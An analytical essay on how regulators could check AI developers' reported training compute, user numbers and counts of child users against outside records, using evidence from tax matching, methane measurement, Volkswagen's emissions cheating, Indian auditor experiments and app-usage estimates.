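An employer that understated a worker's wages would also lose a deduction from its own taxable profit. If it did so for a thousand workers, it would have to trust all of them to keep quiet. Records from companies that buy from each other are less reliable. In Ecuador, 26% of returns declared lower costs than suppliers had reported. Most of these came from companies with no tax to pay, but 5% of the returns that showed tax due did the same. If a buyer hides a purchase and the seller hides the sale, their records agree and the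 tax authority sends no notice.

A cloud provider's interests are harder to predict. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, rents it computing power and builds competing models. Amazon and Google have the same three relationships with Anthropic. As an investor, a provider may gain if the developer stays below a legal threshold, or if the developer looks bigger than it is. As a competitor, it may gain if the developer is embarrassed, and as a supplier, it wants to keep a large customer. A provider that forged a bill would have to enter the false figure in its own accounts, where financial auditors might find it. It could help a developer more safely by keeping vague records or answering a regulator slowly.

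Only a few companies can rent out enough chips to train a leading model. A developer that wanted a false record would therefore need help from only one or two providers, whereas a dishonest employer needs its whole workforce to stay silent. But because there are so few providers, regulators could cover most rented computing by requiring reports from a handful of companies.

Matching those reports to a developer's figures would take more than a customer's name. Tax authorities match records using a number that identifies the same person or company in each one. A cloud bill identifies an account, which may belong to a subsidiary or a reseller. It also covers hours of chip use, while California's threshold applies to the operations used to train a particular model. New York requires large developers to state their owners and addresses, which could help a regulator find related companies. Linking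 chip-hours to a model would require another record, such as an identifier that the developer gives each large training run and the provider enters on the bill.

A greater difficulty is that a developer training on its own chips in its own data centre has no cloud provider to report on it, just as a shopkeeper has no employer to report their income. A law that required reports only on rented chips might also encourage developers to buy their own. Blank and Glogower describe this weakness in US tax rules, which require reports on particular activities, such as paying wages or interest, so wealthy people can earn money in ways nobody reports. They suggest also requiring reports on a person's financial accounts once their income or wealth passes a threshold, such as $2 million in taxable income. The equivalent for AI would be to require reports from everyone who supplies a large developer with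 chips, cloud services or electricity.

Such a duty could meet strong opposition. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed that banks report the total flowing into and out of accounts with more than $600 of activity, a threshold it later raised to $10,000. Legislators, taxpayers and banks objected, and the legislation that Congress considered did not include the proposal.

As with incident counts, incomplete records can still expose a compute figure that is too low. If a developer reports a total of 5 × 10^25 operations but its cloud bills cover enough chip-hours for 8 × 10^25, it has left something out. The same bills could not disprove a report of 20 × 10^25, because the developer could have run the rest on its own chips. Partial records are useful in tax collection because people usually want to declare too little income, and they are useful for checking compute figures just under a legal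 threshold because developers also have a reason to report too little.

What happened to costs in Ecuador could happen to compute allocation, the division of a developer's computing capacity among training, research, serving customers and other uses. Suppose a developer reports using 1.5 × 10^26 operations in a year, including 0.9 × 10^26 to train its largest model, but its providers' records show at least 3 × 10^26. The developer could correct the total and attribute the whole increase to answering customers' questions. The total would match the outside records, but the training figure would still be below California's threshold of 10^26, and nobody outside the company would have checked it.

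User figures have a similar weakness. App stores might confirm how many people installed a chatbot, but the developer might still be the only source for how many of them are under 18. A developer might also accept that a reported incident happened but say the harm was too slight to meet the legal definition. In both cases, the regulator needs a second record of how users or incidents are classified, as well as of the total, or the power to audit the classification.

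Carrillo and colleagues also suggest allowing tax deductions only for costs that are easy to verify. A legislature could similarly base AI developers' duties on a figure that outsiders can check, such as the total computing capacity a company controls, rather than the number of operations used to train one model. Developers would then gain nothing by reporting computing used for training as computing used to serve customers. However, the rule would also cover companies that train no models themselves but run large services on other developers' models.

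## Direct measurement: the evidence from emissions reporting

Tax authorities check reported income against records that employers or buyers keep of the same payments. Methane, a powerful greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas, leaks from gas wells. Nobody buys the leaked gas, so an outsider who doubts a company's figure has to measure the air. Researchers have compared official methane figures with readings from aircraft and from instruments downwind, and have found large gaps even where nobody seems to have lied.

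### How a correct report can be wrong

Companies and governments usually calculate emissions instead of measuring them. They multiply a measure of activity, such as the number of valves in use, by an emission factor, which is the average release that earlier researchers measured on a sample of valves. *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) builds its national inventory this way, scaling up measurements of activities like well completions and parts like valves and seals.

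Suppose a company runs 500 devices and the official factor is 0.1 kilograms of methane an hour for each, so it reports 50 kilograms an hour. If a storage tank hatch has stuck open and is releasing another 100 kilograms an hour, the site emits three times the reported amount, even though the company counted its devices correctly and used the required factor. An AI developer could make the same kind of honest error if it calculated training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it processed, and the formula left out failed runs.

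### Measuring methane from the air and downwind

In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) relied mainly on measurements taken downwind of whole sites, with little or no warning to the operators. They estimated that the industry released 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, or 2.3% of the gas it produced. This was about 60% more than the 8.1 million tonnes in EPA's inventory. Measurement error could not explain the gap, since the low end of the measured range was about 20% above the high end of EPA's. EPA later lowered its figure for 2015, which widened the gap to 70%, according to *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*.

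Alvarez and colleagues checked their site measurements against measurements of whole regions, mostly from aircraft. In nine regions that produce about a third of US gas, the two totals differed by 11%, which is within the margin of error. Totals added up from individual components were lower than both. When the team rebuilt the component-based inventory with newer emission factors, emissions from production came within about 10% of EPA's figure, so outdated factors were probably not the main problem. Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, had found a similar shortfall in the Barnett Shale, a gas field in Texas, where the component total was two-thirds of the total from whole-site measurements.

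Both studies identify malfunctions as the cause. Alvarez and colleagues cite an aerial infrared survey of about 8,000 sites that found large plumes at about 4% of them. Nine in ten plumes came from storage tank hatches and vents. The survey did not detect the two largest sources in EPA's inventory, presumably because they release gas too slowly for the camera to pick up.

Researchers who measure individual parts can easily miss large leaks. They need the operator's permission to enter a site, and operators with clean sites may be more willing to give it. Workers may also fix problems before the researchers arrive, and a large leak can be too dangerous to measure up close. A team measuring from a public road downwind avoids most of these problems.

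*US oil and gas system emissions* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined about a million site measurements from 15 aerial campaigns. On average, emissions were about three times the government's estimate. The six regions surveyed produce 52% of US onshore oil but only 29% of its gas, so the ratio may not hold for the whole country. Evan Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that in most cases roughly 1% of sites caused about half the emissions.

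The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) has since published measurements more than four times as high as EPA's estimates. Losses ranged from under 1% of gas production in some regions to nearly 8% in others. EDF has an interest in high numbers because it campaigns for tighter methane rules, and it employed Alvarez and several co-authors on the 2018 study. But that study also had authors from 15 other institutions, including the US government's measurement institute, and Sherwin did his work at Stanford.

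When a few sites cause so much of the emissions, a small sample is misleading. If 1% of sites cause half of the emissions, a random sample of 50 sites has about a 60% chance of including none of these large emitters, and the estimate would then be about half the true total. A sample needs about 300 sites to have a 95% chance of including even one. An auditor who samples a developer's training runs would face the same problem, because a handful of runs may use most of the computing power. Checking every large run and sampling the rest would be safer.

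The timing of a measurement matters too. *Assessing Methane Emissions from Shale Gas Production in China* found that a few sites gave off 79.6% of the methane, usually in bursts that a single visit could miss. An aircraft that passes once may also measure a site when it is emitting the most. These errors largely cancel over thousands of sites, but one pass is weak evidence of what one company emitted in a year.

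### A wrong formula or a false report

*Methane Venting at Cold Heavy Oil Production with Sand (CHOPS) Facilities* (Festa-Bianchet, Tyner and colleagues, 2023) describes an aerial laser survey of 962 heavy-oil sites in Saskatchewan, Canada, checked against ground instruments at 11 sites. The sites were venting nearly four times as much methane as the industry had reported. That ratio alone does not show whether operators used a poor method or hid gas they knew about.

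Repeating the company's calculation helps to distinguish a bad formula from bad reporting. If an inspector counts the same 500 devices and gets the same 50 kilograms, the formula is at fault. If the inspector finds 900 devices, the company's report is wrong, through carelessness or deceit. Comparing companies also helps, because a bad formula causes errors at every company that uses it, whatever each stands to gain, while false reports should be most common among companies with the most to lose from accurate figures.

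Changing the formula can also greatly change the reported figure, even when nothing has changed at the wells. In May 2024 EPA issued a rule to "strengthen, expand and update" methane reporting by oil and gas companies (*Methane Emissions Reduction Program and GHGRP Subpart W*). *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that one industry consultant predicted some companies' reported methane would rise to between four and ten times its old level, while another expected an increase of about 16%. The gas producer EQT cited the rule as one reason its reported methane rose for 2025. That rise may not mean that EQT leaked more methane or that its earlier reports were dishonest.

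Companies that report honestly may still have helped keep a bad formula in place. Santarsiero used records that the National Security Archive (2026), a research institute in Washington, obtained through a freedom of information request. Many oil and gas companies publicly asked the EPA to keep its greenhouse gas reporting programme, while the industry privately pressed it to weaken the new methane rule. AI developers will have similar reasons to argue over how regulators define a training run or an active user. A regulator that accepts a lenient definition cannot later call figures that follow it false.

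The programme may not survive. About 8,200 large emitters report to it, and EPA plans to drop 46 of the 47 source categories, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. The proposal (EPA, 2025) would also suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034, in line with a law Congress passed in 2025. In February 2026, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for the 2025 reports to 30 October and deferred the rest of the proposal. By mid-2026 EPA had not finalized the repeal, and states were expanding their own programmes, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. If the federal reports stopped, aircraft could still measure a region's methane, but researchers would have far fewer company figures to compare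 with those measurements.

### Chinese power plants under a stricter limit

China requires many coal power plants to run instruments in their chimneys that record sulphur dioxide every hour. In July 2014 the legal limit for existing plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' own readings with NASA satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide in the air above them. Emissions from other chimneys can distort the satellite measurements, so the study used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal-fired capacity within 35 kilometres.

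Where the limit was 200, the plants' instruments showed a decline of about 28%, and the satellite showed a decline of about 19%. Among plants that were even more isolated, the two declines were nearly identical. Where the limit was 50, the instruments showed a decline of about 40%, but the satellite showed no change.

Karplus and colleagues consider it plausible that some plants in the strict areas falsified readings or left out bad ones. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit. Plants in these areas also tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data, a pattern that did not appear elsewhere. However, a plant could have produced the same mismatch with accurate readings by shifting work to dirtier boilers that had no instrument. The researchers found no sign that neighbouring factories had made up the difference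 by polluting more.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. The strict areas had only 190 monthly observations, which implies about seven plants, compared with 711 observations elsewhere. If the satellite readings had tracked the instruments as closely there as they did elsewhere, they would have fallen by about 28%. The shortfall from that figure is about 1.8 standard errors, allowing for the uncertainty in both measurements and assuming their errors are independent. This is just under the 1.96 at which the decision rule described earlier would flag a report.

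Cheating was also far from universal. After the deadline, readings in the strict areas met the new limit only about half the time, which means many plants were openly reporting violations. A regulator that wants to catch false compute figures could look most closely at developers that would take on new duties if they reported a figure above the threshold, though some of them will have honestly stayed below it.

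### Tests that the tested party can see coming

Carmakers used to prove that their cars met US pollution limits mainly in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it harder to blame the instruments or the driving.

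The road tests did not show why the Volkswagens polluted so much. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's air regulator tested repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The company admitted the cause in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's diesel models. Software in the cars used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognize a laboratory test, and it fully ran the pollution controls only during one. The laboratory tests accurately measured the cars, but in a state that drivers seldom experienced. A benchmark can likewise accurately score a special version of a model that the public never uses.

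Polluters can evade emissions tests without software if the authorities publish the testing dates. Many US air monitors sample soot and dust on only one day in six, and the EPA posts the schedule online in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution around these monitors on sampling days and other days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on sampling days, and more than 7% lower in counties whose recent pollution had come close to the legal limit. The gap disappeared when a monitor closed, and Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day.

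Local governments may have helped lower pollution on days when the monitors were sampling. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue an air-quality warning, which asks residents to cut pollution, on those days. The annual average could therefore be too low even if every reading was accurate.

The satellite passes over each place once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and Zou could detect such a small difference only by averaging 13 years of data. The method can show that gaming happens around monitors in general, but it cannot identify the factory responsible. Daily sampling would stop the gaming at a cost of roughly $20,000 a year for each monitor, or about $12 million for the 600 or so on the six-day schedule, by EPA's estimates from 1993. Sampling on secret, random days would also remove the opportunity, but EPA chose a fixed cycle to avoid the administrative cost. An AI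 regulator could do something similar by asking a developer how it had divided its computing capacity on a few past dates, chosen only after they had passed.

The operator of a pollution monitor can also switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tested more than 1,300 US monitors for shutdowns that coincided with pollution warnings. One in Jersey City, already under suspicion, took 33% fewer samples on warning days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern. Regulators should therefore record gaps in the data as carefully as the data themselves, and check what else was happening during each gap.

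### Who pays the checker

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the going price was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

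Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee.
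- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements.

To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers sent the same agencies to a random sample of the other plants. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The rate of false reports was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower under the new system. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new system, so the false reports under the old one were not just the work of a few dishonest firms.

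Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audit. The biggest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Honest auditing also cost more. The fixed fee was 45,000 rupees an audit, according to J-PAL, an MIT research centre that runs such experiments, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.

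Random assignment does not keep a checker independent if it can earn money from the checked party in other ways. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, examines Chinese cities whose air-monitoring stations are run by outside firms. The cities did not choose these firms, but some gave them other contracts, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time the contracts were signed. After a reform, officials young enough to be promoted drove an increase in such contracts, while those aged 58 and older did not respond. If governments assigned evaluators to AI developers and paid the evaluators from a common fund, they would also need to limit the consulting work, computing credits and early access to models that evaluators could accept from those developers.

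## Checking user numbers and traffic

Outsiders have more independent data on user numbers than on most of the figures developers report, because a chatbot's users leave traces with app stores, web browsers, network operators and card companies, and survey researchers can ask people whether they use it. But few of these sources count individual people, and the developer may not either.

### How OpenAI counts ChatGPT's users

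ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had announced 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC in November that "1.2 billion people across the globe come to us every single week", according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

On 4 December, social media users began circulating a footnote from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. As Radar Digital describes the footnote, OpenAI counted logged-in users by their login details and everyone else by cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone with a work account and a personal account would count as two users. So would someone who used ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop while logged out, and if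 they cleared the laptop's cookies midweek, they would count as three. The method can also undercount, since a family sharing one account would count as one user.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the excess is. Radar Digital found no proof of deliberate manipulation and no reliable public estimate of how many people the 1.2 billion represents. It is also unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its announcements, or whether the footnote still describes its method. OpenAI announced the study in *How people are using ChatGPT* as research on consumer use, so the footnote may never have applied to business accounts.

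Friar's word "people" matters because Meta's advertisers sued over the same practice of presenting a count of accounts as a count of people. OpenAI has also used the 1.2 billion figure in its marketing to advertisers, although it shows ads only on its Free and Go plans. The company may now have less reason to inflate the number. Bloomberg reported, also on 4 December, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told staff to prioritize a measure of expected future revenue over user numbers.

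OpenAI's other publications are not enough to check its figure of 1.2 billion users. *Signals individual data* (2026) gives shares of messages by topic and ranks countries by messages per person, using a sample from individual plans. It leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and gives no user count. The charts in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover only users over 18 who were active in the seven days before each month began, so their growth may differ from that of the 1.2 billion.

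### What each outside stream measures

Firms such as Sensor Tower estimate an app's audience from a sample of phones whose owners have agreed to share their usage, often through another app. They combine the sample with download rankings and other data, then scale the result up to whole countries. People willing to share their usage may differ from everyone else, and a small sample in a populous country can make the worldwide estimate wrong by millions of users.

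Independent sources also differ in what they cover. AIWatch, a Chinese research team, put ChatGPT at 1.547 billion monthly app users in October 2026, according to 新浪网's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026). AIWatch's data cover only Apple's and Google's app stores. Most Android phones in China use other stores, so AIWatch warns that its figures for Chinese apps may be far too low.

Leaving out website users can matter even more. Dunya News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026) cites Sensor Tower's estimate that Claude's app had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter. International Business Times cites the same firm's estimate of about 245 million users in May across web and apps. If the two estimates are comparable, more than three-quarters of Claude's users did not use the app.

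Web-traffic firms such as Similarweb work from samples, which they build from browser extensions, data bought from other companies and traffic records that some site owners share. Employers often block extensions on work computers, so these samples probably miss some office use. The firms count visits more accurately than they count people, because one person's phone and laptop can look like two visitors.

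Even an exact count of visits would not show how many people made them. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions on web and app in September. That is about 12 sessions per user each week if ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and about 18 if it has 800 million. The higher rate is still plausible for something people use at work.

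Network operators can also provide evidence from address lookups. Before a device can open a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address on a domain-name server. Cloudflare, a network company, runs a public server that handles these lookups, and its Cloudflare Radar service uses them to rank sites by popularity. The ranks don't show how many people use a site, because devices store and reuse addresses, a whole office may appear as one source, and automated programs look up sites too. The ranking is more useful for spotting change. If a developer reported that its audience had doubled while lookups of its site stayed flat, an analyst would have a reason to ask why. Cloudflare also sells services to OpenAI, so analysts need to check the independence of its data as they would any other supplier's.

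Firms that track card spending buy anonymised transactions from banks or budgeting apps and count how many cards pay a given company. Free users don't appear in this data, and a subscription bought through a phone may show up only as a payment to Apple or Google.

Spending is a very poor guide to audience size. In AIWatch's October data, in-app purchases came to $0.31 per monthly user for ChatGPT and $0.84 for Claude. Google's Gemini had 667 million monthly app users and took in about $7 million. An analyst who applied ChatGPT's rate to Gemini's revenue would infer about 23 million users, roughly a thirtieth of AIWatch's estimate. Card data are better for testing claims about paying subscribers, provided the analyst knows the prices.

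Official household surveys count people, and they start from a random sample of the population instead of volunteers. But respondents forget, and some don't realise that a tool they use counts as generative AI. Most official surveys also run only once a year and take months to publish, so their figures can be out of date for a service that can add 200 million users in two months.

### Testing 1.2 billion weekly users against 1 billion monthly users

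Sensor Tower estimated about 1 billion monthly app users for May, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. At face value, these figures conflict, because a service cannot have more weekly users than monthly users.

At least four things could explain the excess, and any one of them would be enough.

| Explanation | What would close the gap by itself | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
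| Growth since May | App users growing 4.7% a month for four months | The same firm's estimate for September |
| People who use only the website | One monthly user in six | A panel that follows the same people across phones and computers |
| Duplicate accounts and cookies | 20% more accounts and cookies than people | A survey asking people how many accounts and devices they use |
| Error in the app estimate | An estimate 17% too low | Apple's and Google's own records of active users |

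Growth probably explains most of the gap. According to Sensor Tower figures reported by TechSpot, ChatGPT's monthly users grew 62% in a year, or about 4.1% a month, which would have brought them to about 1.17 billion by September. Website users would have to account for only the small remainder. Claude's ratio of web to app users can't simply be applied to ChatGPT, since programmers may account for much of Claude's web use, but a small fraction of that ratio would be enough to close the rest of the gap.

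AIWatch's estimate removes the gap entirely. It had ChatGPT's app users rising 4.6% in October, which implies about 1.48 billion in September.

The two firms' figures for Claude are consistent. If Sensor Tower's May figure of 56 million kept growing at the 640% annual rate it reported, it would reach about 129 million in October, close to AIWatch's 124 million for that month. The same calculation for ChatGPT gives 1.22 billion, and AIWatch's figure is 27% higher. Either ChatGPT's growth sped up after May or at least one firm's estimate of ChatGPT's audience is wrong.

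OpenAI's own announcements suggest that its user growth has sped up. The company claimed more than 900 million weekly users in late February, and *OpenAI says weekly users top 900 million as AI reshapes work* (Lagonsin, 2026) shows it still using that figure in April. At the end of July, Hess reported that internal data put the count just short of 1 billion. A day later, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (CP24, 2026) reported the company's announcement that it had passed that mark. The count therefore rose by at most 11% in five months, and then by about 20% in the next two months.

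Students returning in September might account for part of that jump. A broader definition of a user might too, for instance if OpenAI had started to include more logged-out visitors. OpenAI could rule out the second explanation by publishing the July and September figures under one definition. AIWatch's higher estimate is some evidence of real growth, unless AIWatch adjusts its model to fit OpenAI's announcements.

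Session data are less consistent with OpenAI's user counts. OpenAI's count of weekly users grew from just over 700 million in late July 2025 to 1.2 billion over the next 14 months, an annual rate of up to 59%. Sessions across the six chatbots that Graphite tracks rose only 37% in the year to September, and ChatGPT's sessions may have grown more slowly, since its share of web visits to chatbots fell during 2026. If both sets of figures are right, the average user OpenAI counts is opening ChatGPT less often.

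The fall in estimated sessions per user seems inconsistent with OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT more often over time, and with Sensor Tower's (2026) projection that time spent on generative AI apps would more than double in a year. Occasional new users could pull the average down while older users visit more, or people could be having fewer but longer sessions. A growing share of duplicates in the user count would produce the same pattern, as would an error in the session estimates, so the discrepancy is little more than a reason to ask OpenAI for its split between logged-in and logged-out users.

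This test would detect only a large overstatement in the 1.2 billion weekly figure. If app growth and a one-in-six share of web-only users put the monthly total at 1.4 billion in September, with an error of 0.30 in that estimate and 0.05 in the report, the decision rule described earlier would flag a weekly figure only if it were more than 1.8 times the monthly estimate, or above about 2.5 billion. OpenAI could then have announced 2.4 billion, twice its actual figure, and passed.

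Knowing how often people return would make the test much stricter. With 1.4 billion monthly users, 1.2 billion weekly users would mean that 86% of them returned each week. If a reliable panel found that only 60% did, the expected weekly figure would be 840 million, and the test would flag a claim of about 1.5 billion or more.

### ChatGPT search and Eurostat's survey

OpenAI does not regularly publish user counts by country that could be compared with national surveys. It does report figures for the European Union, because of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users there in the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026. The second figure was the latest available when the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026.

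Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found in its 2025 household survey that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI tools in the previous three months. The EU has roughly 330 million people of that age, so the survey implies about 108 million users. This total and the monthly figure for ChatGPT search look like another pair that can't both be right. People who search with ChatGPT are a subset of people who use any generative AI, and a three-month window should include more of them than a one-month window.

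The dates explain most of the gap. Countries mostly interview people in the first half of the year, so the survey describes the spring of 2025 or a little before. OpenAI's figure covers April to September, and its audience was growing very fast. It had reported only 41.3 million users for the six months to March 2025. Assuming steady percentage growth between the midpoints of the two periods, the count at the start of April 2025 would have been about 70 million. That is around two-thirds of Eurostat's total, a believable share for the best-known chatbot.

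Other differences remain even when the dates match:

- Eurostat leaves out people under 16 and over 74. OpenAI's count can include both, and checking ages needs methods of its own.
- OpenAI opened search to people without accounts in February 2025, so the count may include several cookies for one person.
- A person who uses ChatGPT without triggering a search belongs in Eurostat's figure but not in OpenAI's.
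- Some people who see AI-written answers may tell an interviewer that they have never used generative AI.

The search count can also rise without any new users. In an interview summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that OpenAI counts a search whenever a user's question triggers a web search. If OpenAI adjusts the model to search more readily, more existing users will be counted as search users. Such a change could explain some of the near-tripling in 2025.

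The 2026 survey allows a stricter comparison because OpenAI's user count has grown so much. OpenAI's figures of 159.1 million and 185.6 million for the two latest periods imply about 172 million at the start of April 2026, or 52% of the EU's 16-to-74-year-olds. If Eurostat's result for 2026 were 40%, or about 132 million people, about 40 million of the users OpenAI counted would have to be duplicates, people outside that age range, or people who answered the survey incorrectly. The EU has only about 50 million residents aged 5 to 15, and few people aged 75 and over are likely to be heavy users, so duplicates would probably have to make up much of the difference.

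### The court rulings on supervisory fees

Designated very large platforms and search engines pay the Commission an annual supervision fee. The fee depends partly on their average monthly users in the EU and is capped at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income. A company therefore has a financial reason to dispute a high count even after it has passed the 45 million threshold.

Meta and TikTok both challenged their first fees. TikTok argued, among other things, that the Commission had counted people twice if they switched between a phone and a laptop. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method of calculating user numbers in the decisions themselves. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general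 rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. It kept the fees in place provisionally to give the Commission time to correct this.

The rulings did not establish that the user numbers were wrong, and the Commission described the correction as purely formal. The rulings still matter for the use of outside estimates in enforcement, because a regulator with an excellent estimate can lose in court if it has not first adopted its counting method in the right legal form.

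### Use that apps and websites don't show

Much of the use of AI models happens outside the developer's own app or website. Other companies connect their software to the developer's through an application programming interface (API) and send text to the model that way. For example, a bank's customers may talk to a chatbot running on an OpenAI model without knowing it. App and web panels record only that they used the bank's app or website, and a household survey records whatever they believe they were using.

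When a cloud provider resells a developer's model, the provider's customers might be counted in its own figures, the developer's, both or neither. An analyst comparing two developers should find out how each counts use of its models through resellers and within other products, because a developer that includes this use could look much larger than one that doesn't, even if both have the same number of direct users.

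Developers usually measure API use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In a 2026 blog post, the software company Panto says OpenAI's API processes 15 billion tokens a minute, which would be about 650 trillion in a 30-day month. Nobody can convert that into a number of users, because token use varies too much from one user to another. If a short conversation takes 1,000 tokens and a coding agent uses 10 million in a day, one agent uses as many tokens in a day as 10,000 conversations.

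Outsiders have little data for checking the token volumes that developers report. Services that route requests among many developers' models can publish their own totals, but these cover only customers who use such a service. API customers have the best records, because their bills normally state how many tokens they bought. A regulator could ask a developer for its customer list and collect bills directly from all the largest customers and a random sample of the rest. Those bills would not cover tokens that the developer uses itself or gives away, so the regulator would still have to rely on the developer's own figures for its chatbot, which may be its largest source of tokens.

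## Checking how many users are children

A developer may know how many accounts it has without knowing how old their owners are. It can ask users for their date of birth, estimate their age from their behavior, or check their face or an identity document.

### Where a developer's age data come from

Asking users their age is easy, but children have reasons to lie. Many services refuse users under 13, so a ten-year-old who wants an account has to claim to be older. Teenagers may also lie because a true answer brings restrictions. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to age prediction* that ChatGPT automatically applies extra safeguards to people who say at sign-up that they are under 18. Few adults have a reason to claim to be 15, so counts of children based on stated ages tend to be too low.

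A false birth date can make a company's record of a user's age wrong for years. If a ten-year-old claims to be 13, the company's records will list the child as 16 when they turn 13, and as an adult when they turn 15.

OpenAI also estimates users' ages. According to its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, its system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The system can move an account into ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted mode that OpenAI launched in August 2026, even if the user gave an adult's birth date. Adults moved by mistake can reverse the change by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company.

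These identity checks mostly correct cases where an adult was put in teen mode, because that adult has a reason to prove their age and a 15-year-old classified as an adult does not. OpenAI also has a financial reason not to detect teenagers, since it shows no ads in teen mode.

### What OpenAI discloses about teenagers

OpenAI published its first report on teenage use on 7 October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI found that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. The article doesn't give the number of teenage accounts, so readers can't tell whether "fewer than 2%" means thousands of teenagers or millions.

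The averages also depend on who OpenAI classifies as a teenager. In the accompanying post, *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, OpenAI says teen mode applies to "accounts identified as under 18". If the figures cover only those accounts, they leave out teenagers who passed as adults, and those may be the heaviest users.

### Australia's comparison of surveys and company figures

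In September 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked eight social media services how many monthly users they had in each age group. It also surveyed 1,504 children, including 455 aged 13 to 15, about the services they had used since January. eSafety's *Behind the screen* (2025) reports both sets of results.

In the survey, 63% of 13-to-15-year-olds had used Snapchat, and 95% of those had their own account, so 60% of the age group had one. Based on population shares in eSafety's *Children and Social Media Methodology Report* (2025), Australia had about 950,000 children of that age. That makes about 570,000 account holders, compared with the 439,000 that Snapchat reported.

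| Service | Account holders aged 13 to 15, from the survey | Range from sampling error | Monthly users aged 13 to 15, reported by the company | Reported figure as a share of the survey estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 570,000 | 530,000–610,000 | 439,000 | 77% |
| TikTok | 510,000 | 470,000–560,000 | 200,000 | 39% |
| Instagram | 490,000 | 450,000–530,000 | 351,000 | 72% |
| Facebook | 360,000 | 320,000–400,000 | 153,000 | 43% |
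| YouTube | 340,000 | 300,000–380,000 | 326,000 | 96% |
| Discord | 240,000 | 200,000–270,000 | 99,000 | 42% |
| Twitch | 90,000 | 60,000–120,000 | 13,000 | 14% |

Only YouTube's figure falls within the range. Reddit, the eighth service, told eSafety that it did not collect users' ages and could not give a figure, although 8% of the 13-to-15-year-olds had used it.

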